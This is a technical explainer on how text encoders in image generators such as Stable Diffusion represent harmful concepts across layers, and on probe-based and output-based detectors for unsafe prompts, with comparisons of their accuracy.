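# Where text encoders of image models represent harmful concepts, layer by layer

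## What is a text encoder, and what does it mean to probe its layers?

Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux make a picture from a written description, the prompt. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) divides such a model into two parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), and a generator, which uses those vectors to gradually turn random noise into an image. The encoder is a stack of similar layers. Each layer produces its own version of the vectors, and the generator normally receives only the final one.

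People also use these models to make sexual, violent and hateful images, and companies that offer them usually screen the prompts, the pictures or both. Some researchers now look for harmful meaning inside the text encoder. They train simple classifiers, called probes, on the vectors at different layers and measure how well each probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If a middle layer kept the two groups further apart than the final output does, a safety filter would work better if it used that layer. Few studies have compared layers directly.

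### From prompt to picture

*Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traces the prompt "A photo of dog" through the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. That encoder is one half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match captions with images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes how a tokenizer prepares the text. The tokenizer puts the text in lower case, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a dictionary of about 49,000 entries, and adds one marker before the first word and another, called the end token, after the last. The prompt's four words and two markers fill six of CLIP's 77 positions, and padding fills the other 71.

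The encoder then looks up a vector for each token. In the version of CLIP that the first Stable Diffusion models use, this vector has 768 numbers. The encoder adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. *TuneVLSeg* (2024), a benchmark for adapting CLIP-like models to image segmentation, describes this step. At this stage, "dog" has the same vector in every prompt where it is the fourth token. The layers then update each token's vector using context from the prompt. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

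Each layer works in two stages. Attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position by itself. With $Z^{l-1}$ for the hidden states that enter layer $l$, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, a paper on detecting harmful prompts, give the two steps as

$$\hat{Z}^l = \mathrm{ATT}^l(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^l = \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l) + \hat{Z}^l$$

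where ATT is attention and MLP the feed-forward network. (The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors.) In both steps the layer computes a change and adds it to what was there before. Written out over all $L$ layers, this becomes

$$Z^L = Z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\mathrm{ATT}^l(Z^{l-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\right]$$

so the last hidden state of a token is its starting vector plus everything that the layers have added since. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite. Otherwise the contribution stays in the sum, though it may become hard to pick out among the rest.

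Attention itself splits into parallel units, the attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions that may pass information to it, and builds its contribution as a weighted sum. At the end token, head $h$ of layer $l$ contributes

$$c^{l,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

where $z_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the weight on it, and $W_{VO}$ is a learned matrix that determines which part of it the head passes on. The attention output at the end token is the sum of these contributions over all heads in the layer. A researcher can therefore probe the hidden state after a layer or the contribution of a single head, and these are quite different objects. The hidden state after layer 8 contains whatever layers 1 to 8 have added, whereas a head's contribution in layer 8 contains only what that one head adds.

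After the last layer, the encoder normalises the vectors once more. They then guide the image generator through cross-attention, in which each part of the unfinished image takes in information from the text vectors. Yu and colleagues tested which of the 77 vectors matter by blocking some of them and generating images from the rest. Blocking a single word's vector left the overall content intact. Blocking the word and marker vectors together changed the image a great deal, while blocking the same number of padding vectors had a negligible effect. The start marker's vector carries no meaning of its own, yet image generation depends on it.

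What counts as the final output varies between image models. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes how Stable Diffusion 3 combines the outputs of three text encoders, two from CLIP and one called T5. The generator receives the hidden states after the next-to-last layer of each CLIP encoder, plus one pooled vector per CLIP encoder that stands for the whole prompt. It also receives the hidden states after T5's last layer. The model joins the two CLIP encoders' hidden-state vectors, 768 and 1,280 numbers wide, at each position and pads the result with zeros to T5's width of 4,096. This produces a sequence of 154 vectors, 77 from the CLIP pair and 77 from T5. The last CLIP layer influences the image only through the pooled vectors, so a study of this model that treats CLIP's last layer as "the final output" would be measuring something the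 generator mostly does not receive.

### Three encoders

Most of the work on harmful prompts concerns the same three text encoders that Stable Diffusion 3 combines.

| Encoder | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector width | Heads in total | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 12 | 12 | 768 | 144 | causal |
| CLIP ViT-bigG | 32 | 20 | 1,280 | 640 | causal |
| T5-XXL (version 1.1, encoder only) | 24 | 64 | 4,096 | 1,536 | two-way |

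CLIP ViT-bigG comes from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of OpenAI's CLIP. T5 is a Google language model trained on text alone. Image models use only its encoder half. Some newer image models use a large language model as their text encoder instead.

The encoders' sizes are easy to get wrong. "ViT-L" refers to CLIP's image encoder, which has 24 layers, while the text encoder has 12. Radford and colleagues made the text encoder wider in their larger models but not deeper, because they found CLIP's performance less sensitive to the text encoder's capacity. The T5 sizes in the original 2019 paper do not apply either. According to the documentation for T5X, Google's software library for such models, the "xxl" model of version 1.1 has wider vectors and fewer heads than the 11-billion-parameter model it replaced.

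Layer numbers also can't always be compared directly across papers. Layer 12 is the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, but it is halfway through T5-XXL and just over a third of the way through ViT-bigG. Toker and colleagues count 25 layers in T5-XXL, while the table lists 24, probably because they include the word vectors before the first layer as a layer.

### Which positions can draw on the whole prompt

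CLIP's text encoder uses causal attention, which means each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At every layer, the hidden state of "photo" is therefore the same in "A photo of dog" as in "A photo of massacre". Radford and colleagues kept this restriction so that the encoder could still be initialized from an existing language model. They use the end token's vector at the top layer as the summary of the text. During training, CLIP applies a linear projection to this vector and compares the result with an image's vector.

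Wang and colleagues treat the end token as the only one that holds the complete meaning of a prompt, and in CLIP they look for harmful meaning there. This is a good working rule, but slightly too strong. The last word also comes after all the other words, although CLIP's training makes only the end token's vector summarise the prompt. Yu and colleagues also point out that CLIP has a causal mask but no padding mask, so the padding positions after the end token draw on the prompt as well. The generator receives all of these vectors, and Yu and colleagues could change the object or the action in a picture by swapping the vector of a single word. A probe on the end token therefore covers only part of what the generator receives.

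In T5, each token can attend to every token in the prompt, including those after it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, calls this a "fully-visible" mask. The hidden state of "photo" therefore also depends on the words that follow it. No position is the obvious one to represent the whole prompt, so researchers have to choose one or average over all of them. Wang and colleagues use the last token, for consistency with CLIP and to save computation, and report that this works on T5 too.

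### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on an encoder's hidden states without changing the encoder. The researcher runs labelled prompts through the encoder, saves one vector per prompt (say, the end token's hidden state after layer 6), and trains the classifier to predict the label from that vector. The researcher then tests the classifier on a separate set of prompts. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve showing how separability, the ease of telling the two groups of prompts apart, changes with depth.

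The standard choice is logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$ it computes

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are all that training adjusts. For CLIP ViT-L that makes 769 numbers. Training chooses them to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over the harmful prompts and $-\log(1-p)$ over the harmless ones, which penalises confident mistakes most. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe asks how far along it a prompt lies. The probability passes one half where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, which is a flat boundary, so the probe can only succeed if a flat cut roughly separates the groups. Researchers keep probes this simple on purpose. A large classifier could work out for itself that a prompt is harmful from little more than a record of the words, and its score would then say little about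 the encoder.

Like logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis is a linear method. Wang and colleagues use it to look for the direction that pushes the averages of the two groups apart while keeping the spread within each group small. They compute one direction for each attention head and average a prompt's scores over all heads.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, trained probes throughout six models that answer questions about images. They found that the spread of the numbers in a vector can differ substantially from layer to layer, which may make a probe easier to train at one layer than at another. To compare layers fairly, they first subtracted each number's training-set mean and divided by its standard deviation. This makes a flat cut between the groups easier to find but doesn't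 change whether one exists. They also repeated each probe ten times, and the scores varied by about 0.02 on average.

A high score on fresh prompts shows that a linear classifier can read the information at that place in the model, but not that the rest of the model uses it. Theodoridis and colleagues rendered pairs of traffic scenes that were identical except for one feature, such as the presence of a pedestrian. In certain cases, a probe could read the feature from the model's hidden states while the model still answered a question about it wrongly. They had to run separate experiments to show that the directions they had found influence the models' answers. Their models are not image generators, but the same limit applies to probes of text encoders. If a probe finds violence at layer 5 of CLIP, its score does not show whether the generator would draw less blood without that signal.

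A low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the researcher may have lost it by reducing many vectors to one. In the traffic scenes, averaging over the whole image hid which way a pedestrian was facing. Averaging the left and right halves separately sometimes recovered this information, mostly at short range. A probe on the end token also misses information that is present only at the word positions.

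### How to read the scores

Suppose that a probe has judged 100 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 4 | 76 | 80 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that it classifies correctly, here 94%.

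Accuracy makes a detector look better than it is when most of the test prompts are harmless. A filter that flagged nothing would score 80% on this table. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 30% of the harmful prompts but still reached an accuracy of 82%, because most of the test prompts were ordinary image captions. Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero, using $(a - a_c)/(1 - a_c)$ for an accuracy $a$ and a chance level $a_c$. With two groups of equal size, the chance level is 50%, so an accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

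All of these figures except the chance level depend on the score threshold above which the probe flags a prompt. A lower threshold catches more harmful prompts but also blocks more harmless ones. AUROC does not depend on a single threshold, because it is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, counting ties as half. The table allows 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs; if the harmful prompt scored higher in 1,552 of them and lower in the rest, the AUROC would be 0.97. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

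A probe with a good AUROC can still make a poor filter. If only 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, the probe in the table would flag 90 harmful prompts and 495 harmless ones out of every 10,000, so most of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. For this reason, Wang and colleagues also report the true positive rate at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

### Why read the prompt inside the encoder

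A filter on finished images can inspect the picture itself, but only after the whole generation process has run. A separate moderation model can read the prompt beforehand, but this means running another model, built without regard to how this particular image model interprets text. Probing the encoder's hidden states avoids both the wasted generation and the extra model. The encoder already computes these states for every prompt, and a linear probe adds little more than a few multiplications. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 0.64 milliseconds per prompt for their detector on CLIP ViT-L and 6.71 milliseconds on T5-XXL, processing 64 prompts at a time on an Nvidia A800 data-centre chip. If the score crosses the threshold, the generator never starts. A detector on the encoder's final output has much the same advantage, so the reason to read earlier layers or single heads has to be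 that they separate harmful prompts from harmless ones better.

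## Why do early, middle and late layers differ?

Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the previous layer, so a later layer's states, taken across all positions, can't contain any information about the prompt that an earlier layer's lacked. The layers differ in where they hold that information and whether a linear probe can detect it. Harmful meaning often depends on several words, and a probe on a single vector can detect it only after the encoder has combined information from those words in that vector. Later layers may then change the result into a form that is harder for the probe to detect.

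Wang and colleagues also tested their detector with the attention heads of only one layer at a time. The middle layers tended to do best in both CLIP encoders, and the later layers in T5. The explanation above would fit these single-layer tests, but nobody has shown that it is correct. The architecture determines what the first attention step can do, and experiments with harmless prompts give some idea of what happens after that, but most of the rest is conjecture.

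### Early layers and single words

Before the first layer, when a vector depends only on the token and its position, the end token's vector is the same in all prompts of equal length. A probe on it could learn nothing except how long the prompt is. Attention in the first layer brings in the words. For one head, a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot c^{1,h} = \sum_i \alpha_i^{1,h}\, s_i, \qquad s_i = w \cdot W_{VO}^{1,h} z_i^0$$

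Here the score $s_i$ depends only on the token at position $i$, not on the other words in the prompt. The attention weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and add up to 1, so the probe's output is a weighted average of these scores.

Such a probe would tend to wrongly flag "chicken breast" as sexual. It has to give "breast" a high score to catch sexual prompts, and that score is the same after "chicken" as after "naked". Training could compensate with a strongly negative score for "chicken", but this would also lower the score of a prompt for a naked woman holding a chicken. "A bare wall" causes the same false alarm, because "bare" scores the same whatever it describes.

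The probe would also miss harm that comes from a combination of ordinary words, as in "a man lying face down in a pool of red liquid". Because an average can't be higher than its highest term, the probe could flag this prompt only if a word such as "red" scored above the threshold by itself, and then it would also flag many prompts for red cars.

The argument is exact only for a single attention head in the first layer. The feed-forward network that follows is nonlinear and can respond to combinations of words, and heads in the second layer use vectors that already include some context. It is therefore certain that the encoder holds mostly word identity after the first step, and a reasonable guess that it still does for the next few. How quickly a trained encoder moves beyond word identity has to be measured.

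Word order also matters in CLIP because causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "chicken breast", the hidden state of "breast" can reflect "chicken" from the first layer on. In "bare wall", the hidden state of "bare" never reflects "wall", so only "wall" and the positions after it can represent the combination.

### A decisive state in the first layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion that determine whether an object, style, colour or action appears in the picture. They used causal tracing, which compares three runs of the text encoder. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", and the picture no longer matched the prompt. In the third, they kept the same noise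 but replaced the output of one component at one position with its output from the normal run. If the picture then matched the prompt again, they counted that component as a causal state. They measured the match with CLIP-Score, which compares CLIP's vectors for the image and the caption, and used people's ratings of some of the images to set the threshold.

They found only one causal state in the text encoder, the first layer's attention at the last token of the subject, and it was the same for all four kinds of attribute. Editing the encoder gave a matching result. They recalculated one weight matrix in the first layer's attention so that one phrase would produce the output of another. In one test, they changed the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The images' average CLIP-Score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 with the old answer and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 with the new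 one. The same kind of edit did not have the intended effect in any of the other eleven layers.

Causal tracing points to early layers and probing to middle layers because the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing finds a place where repairing one component is enough to repair the picture. This favours early layers, because everything computed afterwards builds on the repair. By the middle of the encoder, the damaged subject has already affected the end token and the padding, so fixing one component at one position leaves the others damaged. A probe only needs the information to be present in a form it can read, so it can succeed at any of these later places. A concept can therefore be easiest to detect in layer 7 even if layer 1 is the only place where a single repair restores the picture. Basu and colleagues did not trace harmful concepts, so interventions on those need separate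 evidence.

The edits also suggest that the early state depends at least partly on particular words. After an edit meant to remove Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it. Basu and colleagues point out that this prompt shares no tokens with "Van Gogh", but that can't be the whole explanation, because the edit worked on "a house in the style of tormented Dutch artist", which doesn't contain the name either. Perhaps that prompt evoked the style only weakly even before the edit. In another test, they replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, but the tower still appeared in pictures of Parisian scenery.

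The result does not hold for all encoders. In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) again found a single causal state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which each use one CLIP encoder. They found none in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion that combines two CLIP encoders, or in DeepFloyd, an open image model that uses T5. One possible reason for the SDXL result is that restoring a component in one encoder leaves the other encoder's output damaged, in which case the result would reflect the test's design more than how CLIP works.

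### How words combine in the middle layers

Diffusion Lens, the method that Toker and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a more detailed picture of how meaning builds up. It takes the hidden states after layer $l$, applies the encoder's final normalisation and lets the generator make an image from the result:

$$I_l = \mathrm{Diff}\big(\mathrm{ln}_f(h^l)\big)$$

where $h^l$ contains the hidden states at all positions, including the padding. The normalisation turned out to be essential, since images made without it were meaningless. Toker and colleagues did this at every fourth layer of two models, DeepFloyd with its T5-XXL encoder and Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a CLIP encoder called OpenCLIP ViT-H. They made four images per prompt and layer. Ten annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about images, then answered about 66,560 questions on what the images showed.

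In T5, prompts that named a single object produced it between layers 4 and 16. Objects with a colour appeared between layers 16 and 20, and pairs of objects with a colour each appeared between layers 20 and 24. For example, "a cow" was complete by layer 8, "a yellow dolphin" not until layer 16, and "a pink snail and an orange donut" was correct only at the last layer.

Images generated from early layers often contained the right objects in the wrong relation to each other, which Toker and colleagues compare to a "bag of concepts". For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 produced a cake decorated with a cloud, and layer 20 produced a cake with clouds as frosting. Only the last layer produced a cake on a cloud. This supports the idea that combining words takes several layers. It also suggests that a prompt that is harmful because of who does what to whom might become readable as harmful at a later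 layer than a prompt that mentions blood.

Familiar animals also appeared in earlier layers. Those with popular Wikipedia pages, such as the kangaroo, appeared as early as layer 8, while accurate images of obscure ones, such as the dik-dik, came mostly from the top layers. If the same is true of harmful content, an encoder would need more layers to represent obscure slang than common explicit words, though nobody seems to have tested this.

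The two encoders differed in ways that roughly match the contrast between CLIP and T5 in the single-layer tests. For rare animals, images from successive T5 layers showed first some animal, then the right kind of animal, such as a mammal, and then the species. In CLIP, the first layer that gave a meaningful image already showed something close to the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it. Toker and colleagues took captions with two nouns, one grammatically dependent on the other, and recorded which object appeared at an earlier layer. In T5, the governing noun appeared earlier in about 51% of cases and the dependent noun in about 35%, regardless of their order in the caption. In CLIP, the caption's first noun appeared earlier in 55% to 58% of cases and the second in 24% to 28%, regardless of their grammatical roles. Each of these groups contained only 40 captions.

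CLIP's causal attention may contribute to the differences between layers. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) explains that this attention lets information from earlier words accumulate in the vectors of later ones, so in "a cat and a dog" the vector for "dog" also contains some information about the cat.

For their main results, Toker and colleagues kept only prompts for which all four images from the last layer were correct. The last layer therefore scores 100% by design, and these results can't show any loss of information near the end. The generator had also learned to work with the encoder's normal output, so it may fail to draw the right content if a middle layer holds it in a different form. Diffusion Lens therefore shows when hidden states become usable for that generator, which may be well after a linear probe could have read them.

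Diffusion Lens also cannot easily show what each attention head contributed. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied it to the image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, an image model that can take pictures as input. The accumulated hidden states gave sensible pictures from about layer 30 of 48, but many of the pictures from single heads looked alike and did not match the input. Among heads whose pictures did resemble the input, the degree of resemblance was only weakly related to how much removing the head changed the encoder's output. Their alternative method amplifies one head's contribution and replaces the output of all later components with values from a noise image. It predicted the effect of removing a head better than Diffusion Lens did, but nobody appears to have applied it to harmful prompts in a text encoder.

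### Does mixing hide harm in the late layers?

Wang and colleagues argue that harm is hard to see in CLIP's final output because adding up the contributions of all heads and layers in one vector entangles harmful meaning with everything else and may lose some information. As evidence, they plot CLIP's summary vectors for about 25,000 harmless, 5,000 openly harmful and 2,000 adversarial prompts (prompts altered to slip past filters), and the groups overlap considerably. In similar plots for single heads, some heads separate the groups clearly.

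The plots are weaker evidence than they look, because they show only the two directions along which the vectors vary most, which principal component analysis finds without using the labels. The final vector in CLIP ViT-L has 768 dimensions, and most variation between prompts comes from subject, setting and style. Two groups of prompts can overlap completely in such a plot and still be easy to separate along one of the other 766 directions.

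What summing does to a linear probe can be worked out. Suppose the averages of the harmful and harmless groups differ by $\delta$, and both groups have the same spread around their averages, given by a covariance matrix $S$. The best linear direction then separates them by $D$ standard deviations, where

$$D^2 = \delta^\top S^{-1} \delta$$

If later layers add content that has nothing to do with harm and has its own covariance $B$, this becomes

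$$D'^2 = \delta^\top (S+B)^{-1} \delta$$

$D'$ can't be larger than $D$, and the two are equal if the added content does not vary along the probe's direction. For example, if two bell-shaped groups have averages 2 units apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction, a threshold halfway between them classifies about 98% of prompts correctly. Adding a lot of unrelated content in other directions would make the groups harder to see in the plot but would not change this accuracy. If the added content instead varies along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of 2, accuracy falls to about 69%. Later layers may also add more evidence of harm, which would increase $\delta$.

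Summing the heads' outputs hurts a linear probe only where other content overlaps with the harmful direction or where one contribution cancels another. Some of this probably happens, because CLIP ViT-L's 144 heads produce 64 numbers each, 9,216 in total, which all feed into the same 768 dimensions, so quite different head outputs can give the same sum. A detector that scores heads separately can also use a different direction for each head, while a probe on the summed vector must apply one direction to all of them. This could explain why scoring separate heads works well even if depth does no damage.

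Two findings count against mixing as an explanation for the results of the single-layer tests. First, T5-XXL also adds every layer's output into one running sum and has twice as many layers as CLIP ViT-L, yet its later layers do best. Second, the single-layer tests used what each layer's heads contribute before it enters the sum, so the decline in CLIP's last layers means that those heads themselves produce less separable output. Mixing could still play a part, because the heads draw on hidden states that are already mixed, but nobody has tested this separately.

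Diffusion Lens gives some independent evidence that late layers can spoil content. Toker and colleagues found that when the final image was wrong for a simple prompt with a coloured object or a spatial relation, some earlier layer had produced a correct image about 80% of the time. This comparison favours the earlier layers, since any of several could supply the correct image, while only one image counted for the last layer. Such reversals were rare for famous people and unfamiliar animals. So late layers seem to lose how concepts combine more often than they lose a single concept, and much harmful content, such as nudity, is closer to a single concept.

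### What CLIP and T5 learned to do

The training objectives suggest a different reason for the contrast between the encoders. OpenAI trained CLIP on batches of $N$ captions and their images. With $t_i$ for the vector that CLIP computes from the end token of caption $i$, and $v_j$ for the vector of image $j$, the text half of the objective is to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,t_i \cdot v_i / \tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,t_i \cdot v_j / \tau}}$$

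where $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how sharply the scores differ. The value is low when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images in the batch. A second term does the same in the other direction, from images to captions. Everything CLIP uses about a caption has to fit into one vector, and the only thing that counts is whether this vector picks out the right image.

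Google trained T5 by deleting short stretches of text and having the model's second half, the decoder, fill them in. The decoder can use the encoder's final hidden state at every position, so the encoder never had to compress a text into one vector. Its last layer had to keep whatever might help reconstruct a missing word, including tone, grammar and exact sense.

These objectives could produce a peak in the middle of CLIP and a late one in T5. CLIP's middle layers would represent the prompt's meaning, and its last layers would keep only what helps match text to images. Nothing in T5 would force such a reduction, so the representation could keep improving almost to the end. Toker and colleagues likewise suggest that the training objective may explain some of the differences they found, though they also mention architecture and training data.

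A fairly good argument against this is that nudity and blood are plainly visible in a picture, so matching captions to images should reward CLIP for keeping them until the last layer. Hateful meaning is often less visible, because a hateful caption and a neutral one can go with the same photograph. If the objective is the cause, hate should fade more than nudity or gore in CLIP's last layers, which would be easy to check with separate probes for each category.

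No known study has isolated the training objective as the cause. CLIP and T5 also differ in size, training data and the direction of attention, and any of these could shift the peak. A controlled test would be to train two encoders of the same design on the same captions, one with each objective, and run the same probes on both.

*DiT-Air* (2025), a study of how to design image models efficiently, varied the direction of attention instead. It compared a standard CLIP encoder with a version in which every token can attend to the whole text and the summary vector is an average over all positions. Both versions classified and retrieved images about equally well, but an image generator using the version with two-way attention consistently produced better images that matched the prompts more closely. The direction of attention can therefore change what a generator gets from the encoder even when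 the objective is still to match captions and images. The study did not probe for harmful content.

### Which layer the generator receives

The layer where a probe detects a concept most accurately is not necessarily the one the image depends on. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the output of CLIP's last layer after the final normalisation, and DeepFloyd does the same with T5. Stable Diffusion 3 mostly uses the next-to-last layer of its CLIP encoders, which *DiT-Air* describes as a common choice in open-source image models.

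CLIP's training gives one possible reason for this choice. The training objective uses only the end token's vector from the last layer, so that layer's outputs at the word positions had no effect on training. A generator that uses the last layer still receives those outputs. The vectors at the word positions one layer earlier did affect training, because the end token drew on them in the last layer.

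The exact choice of layer may not matter much in practice. *DiT-Air* tested several layers of its 24-layer bidirectional CLIP encoder. Layers 12, 18, 23 and 24 gave comparable results, and only layer 6 did worse. Combining the vectors of several layers brought no significant improvement. The hidden states halfway through this encoder therefore already held about as much of what the generator needed as those at the end. This fits the idea that Diffusion Lens detects meaning only at later layers than the ones where it first appears, because its generator had learned to use only one layer. It is also weak evidence against the idea that late layers destroy content, although a generator is far more powerful than a linear probe and may recover information that the probe can't.

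## Is the encoder's final output enough for detection?

Wang and colleagues built their detector, AEIOU, on attention heads because they believe the final output mixes harmful meaning with everything else in the prompt. But the generator works from the final output, at least in the early versions of Stable Diffusion, so any harm that reaches the picture has to be present there in some form, while an inner layer may hold meaning that later layers cancel.

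Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows whether a detector works better on the encoder's final output or on its earlier layers. Three detectors that use only the final output give some idea of how much a classifier can detect from it.

### Detectors that read the final output

Latent Guard checks a prompt against a list of banned concepts. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, run both the prompt and each concept through CLIP and train a small cross-attention layer on the results. One head of this layer computes

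$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_c K_p^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_p = A V_p$$

where $Q_c$ comes from the concept's output vectors, $K_p$ and $V_p$ come from the prompt's, and $d$ is their width. The matrix $A$ should give most weight to the words that relate to the concept, so that with "murder" on the list, "murdered" counts for more than "man" in "a man gets murdered". The detector combines 16 such heads into one vector and compares its direction with that of a vector for the concept. If the two are close enough for any concept on the list, it blocks the prompt.

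For Latent Guard's training, a language model wrote about 32,500 prompts based on 578 harmful concepts and then rewrote each one without the harm, so that "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". Training moves a concept's vector towards that of the harmful prompt and away from that of the harmless one. An image model's operator can later add concepts to the list of those to detect without retraining. On new prompts that named the training concepts, Latent Guard reached an AUROC of 0.985. This fell to 0.914 when synonyms replaced the concepts and to 0.908 when adversarial text did.

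In *GuardT2I*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) turn the final output back into text. They add cross-attention to a language model and train it to reconstruct 10 million image captions from the text encoder's vectors. The captions need no labels and include no adversarial prompts. At test time, GuardT2I checks the reconstruction for 25 explicit words and measures its similarity to the original prompt. A caption about bread and pastries came back almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.99. A prompt about a couple posing with "no clothes in the dark studio" came back as a sentence containing "naked", with a similarity of 0.10.

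The similarity check accounts for nearly all of GuardT2I's detection performance. Across four sets of harmful prompts, it reached an average AUROC of 0.946 alone, compared with 0.597 for the word list and 0.956 for both together. GuardT2I therefore mostly flags prompts that it can't reconstruct. This catches adversarial prompts full of broken words, but it can also flag harmless prompts with rare terms, which Yang and colleagues list among its failures.

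*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is closest to a probe. It passes the end token's final vector to a three-layer neural network, which returns a safety score between 0 and 1. Because the network is nonlinear, its success doesn't show that a linear classifier would work as well. If a prompt scores 0.5 or less, a second step searches for words to remove so that the model can still generate a safe image.

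They chose the end token because it gathers information from the whole prompt. In every prompt they checked, it attended to the other tokens more than any other token did, though CLIP's causal attention makes this almost inevitable. They also describe attention as scattered in the early layers and focused on meaningful words in the later ones, but their numbers barely support this. The share of the end token's attention going to such words rose from 81.3% in the first six layers to 82.1% in the last six for ordinary captions, and from 74.7% to 75.2% for adversarial prompts.

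### What plots of the output can and can't show

In plots by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, CLIP's output vectors for safe and unsafe prompts are mixed together. Qi and colleagues, however, found clear clusters when they plotted the end token's final vector. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared closely matched pairs of prompts written by a language model, while Qi and colleagues compared image captions from the web with prompts from two attack collections.

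Latent Guard reached its AUROC of 0.985 on the same prompts that look mixed in the plot. Its cross-attention layer received only CLIP's output, so that output must have contained the information needed for detection despite the overlap.

The clusters are also unreliable evidence that the final output is enough. Qi and colleagues measured the distance between groups of prompts in the full 768 dimensions with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two groups have the same distribution. The distance from harmless captions was 0.496 for attacks that replace explicit words with innocent ones and 0.993 for attacks that insert strange symbols and word fragments. The two kinds of attack were 1.000 apart. If the measure mainly reflected harm, the two harmful groups should be closer to each other than to the harmless one. It may largely reflect whether a prompt is fluent English.

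### How well SafeGuider detects harm

Qi and colleagues collected 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 attacks that substitute words and 2,000 that insert symbols, and trained SafeGuider on about 80% of them. Among the remaining attacks, SafeGuider missed 2.05% of the sexual prompts with substituted words, 1.34% of those on other themes such as violence and hate, and 1.12% of the prompts with inserted symbols.

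SafeGuider also detected most unsafe prompts in collections it had not been trained on. I2P contains about 4,700 prompts by real users that tend to produce unsafe images, often without explicit words. SafeGuider missed 5.48% of its sexual prompts and 1.40% of the others. It missed 2.78% of the prompts from SneakyPrompt, an attack that searches for substitute words, and 0.46% of those from P4D, an attack that optimises tokens. It missed practically none from Ring-A-Bell, which injects a harmful concept through the encoder's vectors.

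The classifier's false positive rate was 0.15% on 2,000 captions from COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, and 0.70% on captions from the same source as its training data. These results suggest that the final output keeps enough information for good detection, at least with a nonlinear classifier and test sets like these.

SafeGuider has also worked with other encoders, but the evidence for each is less complete. With the OpenCLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, it missed 5.37% of the sexual I2P prompts. For Flux, which uses both CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL, Qi and colleagues reused their CLIP classifier and trained a new one on T5 vectors reduced from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. The miss rate was 6.44%. They state that the end token's pattern recurs in T5, but they report only one set of results for Flux, so it is unclear how much T5's output contributes.

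### AEIOU against the output-based detectors

Wang and colleagues compared AEIOU with Latent Guard and GuardT2I on a pool of about 35,000 prompts. They drew 2,000 at random to train AEIOU and tested on the rest. The harmless prompts were COCO captions, and the harmful ones came from I2P, three other collections of openly harmful prompts and five attack methods.

| Detector | What it reads | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUROC | Time per query |
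|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU on CLIP ViT-L | all heads | 98.3% | 0.85% | 0.999 | 0.64 ms |
| AEIOU on CLIP ViT-bigG | all heads | 97.5% | 0.82% | 0.999 | 1.84 ms |
| AEIOU on T5-XXL | all heads | 97.3% | 1.02% | 0.998 | 6.71 ms |
| GuardT2I | final output | 71.0% | 7.8% | 0.916 | 352 ms |
| Latent Guard | final output | 50.2% | 14.0% | 0.758 | 168 ms |

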